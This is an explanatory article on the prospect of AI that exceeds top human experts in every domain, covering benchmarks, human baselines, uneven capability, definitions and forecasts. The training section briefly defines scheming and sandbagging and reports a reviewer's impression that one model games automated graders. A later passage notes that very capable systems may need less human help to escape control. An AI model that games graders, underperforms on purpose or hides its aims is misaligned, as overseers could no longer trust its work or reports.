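# Risks from AI that exceeds human experts in every domain while its abilities remain uneven

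## How AI ability is compared with human ability, and where it stands

Artificial intelligence systems already outperform skilled people at many kinds of mental work, and the leading AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform the best people at nearly all of it. A top-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, is a system that beats the best human experts at virtually every task a person can do remotely, at comparable speed and cost. No such system exists at the end of 2026. The prospect worries researchers partly because much ordinary safety practice relies on a person who knows better than the machine and can catch its mistakes, and with TED-AI there would be no such person. Even a system that surpassed every expert could still be far better at some things than at others, with weak spots where nobody would think to look for them in a human.

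### Training

Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM is a neural network, a program that turns text into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. The output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has about 175 billion of them.

Training starts by teaching the model to predict the next word. In an example from The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the model receives the words "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he" and assigns every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It should give "deserved" a high probability and "grapes" a low one. A separate program compares these probabilities with the word that actually followed and adjusts the weights that contributed to the error, so that the right word would have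 scored slightly higher. Developers repeat this over a huge collection of web pages, books and video transcripts. The resulting model writes fluently and can reproduce a great many facts, though researchers still disagree about how far it understands them. To turn it into a usable assistant, companies pay people to pick the best of several answers and train the model further on their choices.

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. The model attempts a task, a check returns a reward (the code ran, the answer matched), and training makes the steps that earned the reward more likely next time. The model can learn this way without being shown how to solve the problem, as long as someone supplies a check that works. Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, said in her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness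 Seriously* that this is hard for business strategy, because it takes years to find out which plan was good. Answers in mathematics are right or wrong, and Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives this as part of the reason models improved at mathematics so fast.

A reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and the two can differ. Misalignment means a system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi describes what may be a mild form of it in GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. The model seems very good at producing what an automated grader will score highly, whether or not the user wanted that. This is one reviewer's impression, backed by other users' complaints, not a measurement. Scheming is a narrower and more serious form of misalignment,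 in which a system hides its misaligned aims so that it can act on them later.

Elicitation is getting a system to use its full ability on a task, and poor elicitation can make a system look much less able than it is. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra controlled robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. After the experimenters changed the control software to let the model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in 10 of 10, and its median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. A scheming system might also hide its ability by underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

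### Benchmarks, human baselines and time horizons

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. A human baseline is the score that people get on the same items. When OpenAI tested a model on simple word problems five years ago, the baseline came from children aged 9 to 12. According to Mint, the children scored 60 percent and the model 55, and the researchers were elated.

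A claim that AI outperforms people means little unless we know which people were tested and how many. SimpleBench, a set of over 200 questions on everyday reasoning, many of them trick questions, took its human baseline of 83.7 percent from nine participants. For a time, SimpleBench claimed that this baseline beat every model, the closest being Claude Fable at 81.9 percent, but it has since struck out the claim. A gap of less than two points was weak evidence anyway with only nine people in the baseline.

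A more recent comparison comes from Mercor, a company that supplies human experts to AI developers and so has a commercial interest in the subject. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that Mercor hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. They averaged about 37 percent, and most attempts took between half an hour and three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes. Claude therefore far outperformed junior accountants on four well-defined tasks, but this falls well short of showing that it can outperform the best accountants at the whole job, which includes finding out what the client needs and noticing which documents are missing.

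Test scores can also give a misleading picture of an AI's ability. If the test questions or similar ones were in its training text, a model may be recalling answers rather than reasoning. The Yale Review cites GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training text ended, and much worse on later ones. A network can also be right for the wrong reasons. One that classified skin lesions relied partly on whether a ruler was in the photograph, because doctors' photographs of malignant lesions often included one. A high mark on the bar exam is good evidence of a law graduate's ability but weaker evidence of an LLM's, because the exam was written for people who have not memorized a large part of the internet. Some newer tests use different measures. For the unfamiliar puzzle games in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, for instance, the baseline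 includes the number of actions that people needed.

The time horizon is an attempt to put human and AI ability on one scale across many tasks. It is the length of task, in terms of how long skilled people take, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. METR, the evaluation organization best known for the measure, times skilled people on tasks of different lengths, runs the AI system on the same tasks, fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A system with a four-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take skilled people four hours, though it may finish such a task in minutes. The same system has a shorter horizon at a stricter success rate, such as 80 percent.

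### Uneven capability

All of these measures reduce a system to a number or two, which hides how uneven its abilities are. In her 2025 talk, Toner compared two results. The best models of 2024, among them Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, scored around 50 percent on GPQA, a set of PhD-level questions written so that a web search would not help. Those same models struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice, which a person who can answer such questions can do without thinking. Researchers call this uneven capability, or jaggedness, meaning a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that differs markedly from the human pattern. Toner traces the word to a study co-authored by Ethan Mollick, who drew the limit of AI ability as a ragged line running through tasks that look equally hard to people.

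Models from two years ago are a poor guide to current ones, but current models still fail some elementary tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When the researchers gave credit only for consistent success across repeated runs and close variants of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8 percent. Small error rates compound. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so problems similar to the line-crossing one remain.

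The test exaggerates how often ordinary questions defeat a model, because its designers kept only seed questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. The weakness is also shrinking. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* mentions significant progress on the test over the previous six months.

### Ability at the end of 2026

The leading AI models change from week to week. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th and Google released Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 took first place with 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Fable 5.2 leads only at its most expensive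 setting; one setting lower, thezvi notes, the leading models tie at 62. Noam Brown of OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 Astra as surpassing top human intelligence "in some domains".

Mathematics is the domain where that claim looks strongest. FrontierMath is a collection of research-level problems from Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress. Its hardest problems take a specialist several days, and its top level, Tier 4, has 43 problems. According to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese technology report from September, GPT-6 Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, puts the model's score at 98 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath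 Tier 4 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, and that Epoch had to correct or remove many faulty problems in June.

Those problems had known answers. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that it had set to work on about 4,000 problems, many of them famous open ones. The model used about three hours of computation per solution on average, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). OpenAI has since withdrawn three manuscripts, all from the group without proofs in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. A publicly released model did less well on a fixed test. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, picked 68 unsolved problems in advance and allowed each system $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved about two of them, or 3 percent. No human had solved the other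 66 either, so the result shows a limit of the model but doesn't show that humans are ahead.

People still lead in other areas, including AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps) finish its research tasks alone. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. These rates roughly put the 50 percent time horizon for this kind of work at a few hours. Success varied widely by type of task, with agents succeeding 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that agents remain weak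 at research judgment and at planning experiments, and that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix.

Coming up with a new idea appears harder still. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, the best attempt reached 15 percent of the human method's gain. These early results cover only one technique, and agents might have done better or worse on another.

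AI is closer to human ability in ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning a research project, and graded the output by the standards they apply to colleagues. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the leading models in October, averaged 65 percent. In an earlier trial by one Epoch researcher, AI had failed every task.

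AI ability is also uneven in physical work. Artificial Analysis had nine models steer a simulated humanoid robot through household and industrial jobs. All nine crossed a cluttered warehouse perfectly, but Laurente-Ticong reports that none put a single item of laundry into the washing machine. The test had no human baseline, though most people can load a washing machine easily. Purpose-built systems do better on narrow jobs. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz lines with a 96 percent success rate. The definition of TED-AI excludes physical work, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do laundry.

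The model that wrote the October manuscripts came five years after the one that lost to schoolchildren, and humans may lose their remaining leads in research and office work in less time than that. If they do, what can still go wrong when no human expert is better than AI at anything?

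## What it means to exceed human experts in every domain

Most discussions of AI overtaking people use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has very different meanings. METR's *AGI* collects some of them. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, while other definitions are financial, such as $100 billion in profits. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, wanted a term for the point at which human mental work is totally obsolete, and he proposed TED-AI in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024).

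### The definition, clause by clause

Greenblatt defines TED-AI as AI that strictly dominates top human experts in virtually all cognitive tasks that a person can do remotely. It must also work at least twice as fast as the experts and cost at most five times as much. The experts in the comparison may use only the AI systems available by January 2023.

Strict dominance requires the AI to be better than the expert, not just as good, because an expert who ties with the AI can still do the work and check the AI's. The AI is also compared with a different expert in each field, such as the best tax lawyer in tax law and the best chip designer in chip design, so no person could pass the test. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* makes this point about a similar threshold, which it compares to the combined ability of a large collection of top experts.

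Remote work covers everything an expert does on a screen, including visual and spatial work. A reader of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a forecast by the AI Futures Project, asked whether TED-AI would have to design a machine with hundreds of parts as well as an expert mechanical engineer, and was told that it would. This may be one of the last requirements AI meets, since current models make most of their elementary mistakes in visual perception.

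Because the definition includes the word "virtually", an AI can reach the threshold even if people remain better at one obscure skill for years. Greenblatt doesn't say how many exceptions he would allow, or whether important exceptions count for more than trivial ones. An AI that was worse than people only at judging whether a research plan was safe might meet the definition, but people would still have very good reason to keep that job for themselves.

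The conditions on speed and cost exclude systems that outperform people only by using far more time or money. OpenAI's o3 model outscored the average crowd worker on a set of visual puzzles, but it would not make those workers obsolete because it cost about $3,000 per puzzle, roughly 600 times the $5 or so it would cost to have a person solve one.

Greenblatt first required the AI to cost half as much as the expert. He replaced this rule with the factor of five because AI might never become that cheap relative to experts, however good it became. Once AI outperforms experts, employers will bid up the price of computing and offer experts less, until the two cost about the same for the same work. As an alternative, he suggested keeping the old rule but calculating it with the wages and computing prices that earlier trends would have produced if AI had not automated any labor.

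The January 2023 limit prevents the AI from being compared with experts who use its own answers. Experts already hand some of their work to AI, and a lawyer who copied the AI's answer would always tie with it. The early date also leaves out future experts whose abilities AI has greatly extended. But an AI could beat every expert who has only the tools of January 2023 and still do better with an expert's help than alone. Greenblatt expects human help to be irrelevant by the time TED-AI exists, but that is his prediction and doesn't follow from the definition.

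### Three hard cases

Some knowledge exists only in the heads of the people who use it. An engineer who has run the same chemical plant for twenty years knows which valve sticks in humid weather, and that fact isn't in any AI model's training data. On a literal reading of the definition, she is a top expert whom AI can't beat. Thousands of people like her could keep AI from qualifying as TED-AI until long after it had overtaken humans at everything else that matters.

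One reply is to ask what the AI could do after a month of learning at the plant with the engineer's help. Greenblatt has since moved to a similar view, and now uses "TED-AI" to mean a system that you would strictly prefer to hire over any human expert, leaving aside narrow experience specific to one job. This comparison is fairer because a brilliant engineer from outside would also need time to learn about the valve. But the time allowed for learning matters. Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff allows a year for such adjustments, which is too coarse if the important milestones are only months apart.

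The revised definition also assumes that AI can learn on the job. A plant manager would have good reason to keep the engineer if the AI had to be told about the valve again every morning. In *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, the Romanian news agency Mediafax summarizes a Google DeepMind analysis that lists continual learning among the weaknesses of current models.

Cost is a separate difficulty. Suppose an AI does a job better than an expert and twice as fast, but costs $500 where she charges $100. That price is exactly at Greenblatt's limit, so the AI counts as dominating her. Many employers would still hire her, because her work is good enough and cheaper. Some experts could therefore keep their jobs even if TED-AI existed, which doesn't fit well with the idea that human mental work is totally obsolete.

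The expert might not keep the job for long. In a hypothetical example from the DeepMind analysis, a task that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. The cost would fall by a factor of about four each year, and at that rate the $500 job would cost $100 after about 14 months. Mediafax stresses that such figures extrapolate past trends. Heavy demand for AI could also keep computing expensive, for the reason that led Greenblatt to change his rule. But price matters much less to the safety problem than to the labor market. An employer willing to pay any price for the best answer could buy it from the AI immediately, and the expert might be unable to tell whether it was right.

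The definition also assumes that we know who the top experts are. The best human chess players are rated a little over 2800 and the best programs around 3700, so nobody seriously disputes which are stronger. Persuasion has no such scale. An AI might be the best in the world at getting strangers to give $5 to charity but worse than an experienced priest at getting someone to join a monastery. It might also do well only when it can read what its target has posted online. "Superhuman" is often too vague to settle an argument because two careful judges could disagree about whether such an AI had beaten the best human persuaders, or about who those people are.

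Greenblatt's hiring test is useful here because a charity can choose a fundraiser without ranking every persuader. But employers can choose badly, and AI may win some jobs before it is the better candidate, because training an AI to seem clever is probably easier than training it to do good work in many fields. This risk is greatest in work such as strategy, where nobody can reliably grade the result.

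### Other thresholds near TED-AI

Greenblatt's scale for the approach to TED-AI is the amount by which AI speeds up the labor in AI research. A "3x AI" is as useful to an AI company as having its employees run three times faster, compared with having only the AI of January 2023. Overall progress speeds up by less, because it also depends on computing power. He assumes that two-fifths of progress comes from software and the rest from more hardware. If AI speeds up labor by a factor Y, his estimates for overall progress follow this formula:

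Overall speed-up = 3/5 + 2/5 × [1 + (Y − 1)(1 − t)]

Here t is the share of the gain that a company loses because its researchers have too little computing power for their experiments. With Y = 3 and t = 25 percent, progress runs 1.6 times as fast. For a 10x AI, Greenblatt guesses that progress runs 3.2 times as fast, which implies a loss of nearly 40 percent. For TED-AI, he guesses that labor might speed up more than 30 times, and he mentions rough calculations that overall progress would speed up about 15 times. The 15 looks high by his own formula, which would require labor to speed up 36 times even with no shortage of computing power. He calls all of this very unclear.

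Greenblatt later wished he had added another level, full automation of AI research, which he thinks is probably easier to reach than TED-AI. The AI Futures Project calls a system at this level a Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, describe this level roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. Greenblatt told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI research might be automated early because companies are trying very hard to make AI good at it and its results are fairly easy to check. A SAR could therefore run an AI laboratory while human engineers still designed better gearboxes. The time between SAR and TED-AI might be short, because a SAR could work on its own successor.

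DeepMind's 2023 levels of AGI range from "Emerging", which matches an unskilled person at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", which outperforms all skilled humans. The top level is close to TED-AI in ability, but the levels rank systems by performance and not by price, so a system could reach the top while costing far more than the people it outperforms. *A Definition of AGI* sets a much lower standard, the abilities of a well-educated adult in ten domains.

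In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do through a computer. Developers could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. "Most relevant fields" is looser than "virtually all tasks", though he also expects the system to be better at remote work than the most capable humans. His conditions on speed and numbers are much stricter than Greenblatt's. A few hundred copies of a TED-AI running at twice human speed would make experts obsolete in principle, but they couldn't do enough work to replace most of them. Millions of copies running at the speeds Amodei describes could do more work in a week than any government could review.

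Greenblatt places "very generally superhuman AI" above TED-AI. He expects a TED-AI to seem roughly as smart as a top expert and to outperform experts through other advantages, such as speed and breadth of knowledge. A very generally superhuman AI would be qualitatively much more capable, and he thinks it is hard to say much about such systems. The DeepMind analysis describes superintelligence somewhat more concretely, as a system that consistently outperforms whole teams of specialists in almost every field.

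People often use "superintelligence" for several of these levels. The blogger Zvi (thezvi) applies it to both a SAR and TED-AI in *Quickly, There’s No Time*. According to the headline of Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, experts expect "superintelligent AI" as soon as next year, which a reader could easily take to mean the most extreme level.

### Forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will surpass human professionals differ by more than twenty years. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) for *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. It defined AGI as AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens,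 the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

The experts' answers imply only about a 40 percent chance (half of 80 percent) that AGI arrives by 2050. The date by which they would consider its arrival more likely than not is after 2050.

In their November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues all think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. They assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and they warn that they wrote quickly and may have made modeling errors.

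The two groups are, to some extent, forecasting different things. The institute's definition covers every non-physical occupation, and a few that are hard to automate could add years. Its panelists also have to agree that AGI has arrived, and they may not agree until some time after it is built. The AI Futures Project's wording is looser in places. Its April update required TED-AI only to be "at least as good as" top experts, so matching them would count.

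But the institute's definition is easier to meet in another respect, because the 90th-percentile accountant is easier to beat than the best accountant in the world. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blog post from June 2026, makes it even harder to attribute the disagreement between forecasts to definitions. It defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs, a much lower bar than TED-AI, and gives a 50 percent chance of it by 2034. If definitions explained the disagreement, this forecast would be earlier than the AI Futures Project's forecast for TED-AI, but it is years later.

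Some of the remaining disagreement between forecasts comes from their assumptions about the rest of the world. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible, while the institute's panelists could take into account that governments or companies might slow it down. Forecasts also differ in whether they date AI that can do a job or AI that actually does it. Astral Codex Ten gives even odds that at least ten years will pass between AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. People who think of AGI as a change in the economy will therefore give later dates.

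The largest part of the disagreement seems to be about evidence. The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts sharply this autumn because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone accounts for a speed-up of 1.7 times. By Greenblatt's formula, that would put Anthropic's systems slightly beyond a 3x AI. Even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4 percent. Lifland's median date for a SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027 for reasons unrelated to the definition of a SAR. The institute's panel had answered half a year before METR released its estimate. Zvi, who uses the same terms and has seen the same estimate, still puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent.

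In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that such forecasts match AI's performance in real workplaces. According to internal OpenAI data, the agents' 80 percent time horizon on research tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than the fast forecasts predict. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, while the AI Futures Project relies heavily on METR's estimate for Anthropic. Both could be right about the company they looked at. Anthropic may be progressing faster than OpenAI, or its progress may look less impressive when measured on ordinary work.

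So far, forecasters with shorter estimates have been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the last 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. Experts had also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests reading the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months. Early this year, Amodei said powerful AI might be one to two years away, which the same adjustment would extend to a range from 2027 to about 2032. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had already judged Anthropic's own date unlikely.

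A forecaster's good record over 18 months is weaker evidence for their predictions about TED-AI than for their predictions about coding or mathematics. AI will cross the TED-AI threshold only when it has overtaken experts at nearly everything, so the date depends on the skills in which it takes longest to do so. A forecaster could be right about programming and still be wrong by years about mechanical engineering.

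## What uneven capability means when every score is above the expert's

By the time an AI is a better mechanical engineer than any human, it may have been a better programmer than any human for years. *On Jaggedness* (2026), a short essay, argues that when any very uneven system's worst ability reaches the human level, its average and best abilities are already far above that level. The overshoot is how far its best abilities exceed expert level at that moment. The essay describes a hypothetical AI that could reproduce Einstein's discoveries of 1905 from the physics of 1904, yet still lose to the best human at selling business software.

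Once this AI overtakes the salesperson too, all its scores are above the expert's. It may still have weaknesses, depending on what we compare its abilities with.

### What counts as a weakness

An AI's unevenness is usually judged by comparison with people. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) call a model smooth if its peaks and valleys match those of humans, and jagged only to the extent that they differ. Compared with people, a TED-AI has practically no weaknesses, because it is defined as exceeding human experts in every domain.

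We can also compare a system's abilities with its own best one. Suppose an AI writes software far better than any person but is only slightly better than the best human at finding security flaws. It could write programs too complicated for it to check properly for flaws, and human reviewers would be no help because they are even worse at finding them. Morris and colleagues suggest that very uneven systems may be less likely to escape human control, since they need people to fill their gaps. This protection mostly disappears with TED-AI, because people have almost no abilities that it lacks.

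The last comparison is between an AI's abilities and what the task demands. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a high jumper who reliably clears two metres. She will fail at three, but we couldn't predict that just from knowing that she cleared 85 percent of her past jumps. An AI that cleared three metres would beat her easily and still fail at four. People rarely assign tasks far beyond any human's ability, but they probably would assign them to a TED-AI. For example, they might ask it to cure a disease that no doctor has cured.

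*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to several abilities at once. In its illustration, a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 in four abilities, and a task demands levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system's average level is 2.25 and the task's is 1.25, but the system should fail because the task needs level 4 in the second ability, where the system has level 2. Success depends on the capability floor, the level of the weakest ability that the task requires.

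An AI's weakest abilities limit it most in long tasks. *On Jaggedness* treats a job as a series of steps whose chances of success multiply. If an AI succeeds 99.9 percent of the time at each of nine steps and 90 percent of the time at the tenth, it completes the job about 89 percent of the time. Making the first nine steps perfect would raise this only to 90 percent, while raising the tenth to 99.9 percent would bring it to about 99 percent. The best human might manage the tenth step only 80 percent of the time, so comparing the AI with people would not reveal the problem. The weakest abilities matter less when one success is enough and is easy to recognize, as with a mathematical proof, because the AI can try again.

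### Unevenness across domains, inputs and attempts

A system can be uneven across domains, across inputs within a domain, and across repeated attempts at the same input. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) found the first two in a single test. They gave models from 2025 or earlier 155 open-ended scientific questions and counted how many distinct, coherent ideas each model produced. A single score for science would have hidden that Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in condensed matter physics but worse in nanoscience, while a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was best in neuroscience and weaker in fundamental physics.

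The models also varied from question to question, and the stronger models varied more. They produced a great many ideas for some questions and very few for others, so much of their lead came from a minority of questions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes this pattern as "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, and notes that a small change of wording can move a model from one to the other.

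Holes make it harder to say whether an AI has passed the TED-AI threshold. Suppose the best contract lawyer misreads 20 contracts in 1,000 and an AI misreads only one, but that one contains a clause any law student would have caught. The AI dominates the lawyer at reviewing contracts in general but does worse than the student at reviewing that particular contract. Greenblatt's definition doesn't include a rule for how finely to divide the work. A client would normally choose the AI, unless that one contract was worth more than the other 999 combined.

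Variation between attempts is easy to miss because most benchmarks report a single run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They measured how consistent the outcomes were with this formula, averaged over all tasks:

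Outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A model that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. All the models had low consistency, even though the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers where the settings allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study used only two benchmarks, each with one set of supporting software, so other setups could give different results.

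Two AIs with the same average score can need very different treatment. Suppose one always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and never solves the rest, while the other solves each task four times out of five. Running the second AI five times and taking the majority answer would raise its success rate to about 94 percent, if its errors are independent and its answers are easy to compare. Repetition doesn't help the first AI, but its users can learn which 20 tasks not to give it. Prunty and colleagues argue that a less capable system with predictable failures can be more useful than a more capable one whose failures nobody can anticipate.

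A TED-AI could well be almost perfectly consistent on the tasks in today's benchmarks, but people would then give it harder tasks, and it would solve some of those only some of the time. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the objection that inconsistency might disappear once AI is capable enough. The formula partly supports this objection, since a model that succeeds at every task every time must score 1.

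### The jaggedness index

Morris and colleagues propose a number for how uneven a model is across tasks. It starts by putting every score on a human scale:

z = (model's score − human average) ÷ human standard deviation

The standard deviation is a measure of how widely people's scores spread around their average. A z of 2 means that the model is two of these units above the average person, or the average expert if the baseline consists of experts. Any z above a limit C, for which they suggest 3, becomes C, and any z below −C becomes −C. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

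J = √[(1/N) × Σ(z − average z)²]

N is the number of tasks. J is 0 when the model is equally far above or below people on every task, and it can't exceed C.

The worked example compares two older Google models on two tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 out of 15 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition where the human average is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5, so its z is 1.99. It scored 41 percent on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, where the human average is 64.2 and the standard deviation is 22.8, so its z is −1.02. With only two tasks, J is half the difference between the two z values, or about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's z values are 2.29 and 0.47, so its J is about 0.91. It improved on both tests, but much more on the puzzles, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was weak, and the lower J correctly reflects this more even profile.

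The index can't detect unevenness once every score reaches the clipping limit, C. A hypothetical system, not one from the paper, might score 3, 4, 12 and 30 standard deviations above people on four tasks. With C = 3, clipping turns all four scores into 3. J is then 0, the value for a perfectly smooth model, although the standard deviation of the original scores is about 10.8.

The index could even move in the wrong direction. If the system's predecessor had scored 2, 3, 5 and 8, its clipped scores would be 2, 3, 3 and 3, with a J of 0.43. J would then fall to 0 with the new system, and anyone tracking it would conclude that the gaps had closed, even though the real spread had grown from about 2.3 to 10.8.

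This would happen to almost any TED-AI. If experts' scores follow a normal distribution, the best expert in a thousand scores a little more than three standard deviations above the average. An AI that beats the best expert in every domain is therefore above the limit in all of them, as long as the tests are hard enough to show it.

Removing the limit would not solve the problem, because many tests are not hard enough. A perfect score gives a z of 2.50 on AIME 2025 and 1.57 on ARC-AGI-1. An AI with perfect scores on both would still have a J of 0.47, entirely because the tests have different maximum z values.

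Without the limit, one extreme score could dominate the index, and a task that no human can do at all could make z infinite. Morris and colleagues call the limit somewhat arbitrary and recommend looking at the full set of scores as well as J. The index is a reasonable summary for current models, which still fall below people on some tasks.

### Two other profiles

*A Definition of AGI* gives full marks for a still lower level of ability, that of a well-educated adult. Each of its ten domains counts for 10 percent of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57 percent.

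| Domain (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |

The ten domain scores are more informative than their total. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, which a system needs for learning on the job, and a model could score zero there and still reach a total of 90 percent. The domain scores also give a different picture from the two Gemini tests. GPT-5's total is twice GPT-4's, but the standard deviation of its ten scores is slightly larger, at 3.1 points compared with 2.7. Whether a newer model looks more or less even than an older one depends heavily on which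 tasks are tested.

The table doesn't measure differences in ability above the human level. GPT-5 already scored the full 10 percent in mathematics, and a model that could prove famous conjectures would score the same. A TED-AI would presumably score 10 percent, or very close to it, in every row.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has tried a scale with no fixed top. It builds on a method from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that places models and benchmarks on a single scale, based on which models succeed at which benchmarks. The lab added groups of people as if they were models. Average humans scored 0.55, skilled generalists 1.54, domain experts 2.54, committees of experts 2.97 and top performers 4.53. GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scored 2.81, between an expert and a committee. The scale can extend past 4.53 as long as the best models have not saturated some benchmarks.

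Placing people and AI on a single line only works if they find the same things difficult. They often don't, so the lab set aside 8 of its 38 benchmarks, including tests of common sense, because their difficulty for humans and for AI differed too much. When it included all 38, average humans ranked above domain experts. Most of the average humans' scores came from common-sense tests that were easy for them and hard for AI, and the method counted success on those tests as evidence of great ability. Much of the error came from missing data, since nobody had given the average humans the hard scientific tests. Filling the gaps with estimated scores mostly corrected the order.

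Leaving out the eight benchmarks is sensible when measuring how good models are at technical work. But it removes the tasks on which AI differs most from people, so the resulting scale can't show how uneven a model is. An AI could pass the top performers on this scale and still be worse than an average person at the tasks the lab left out.

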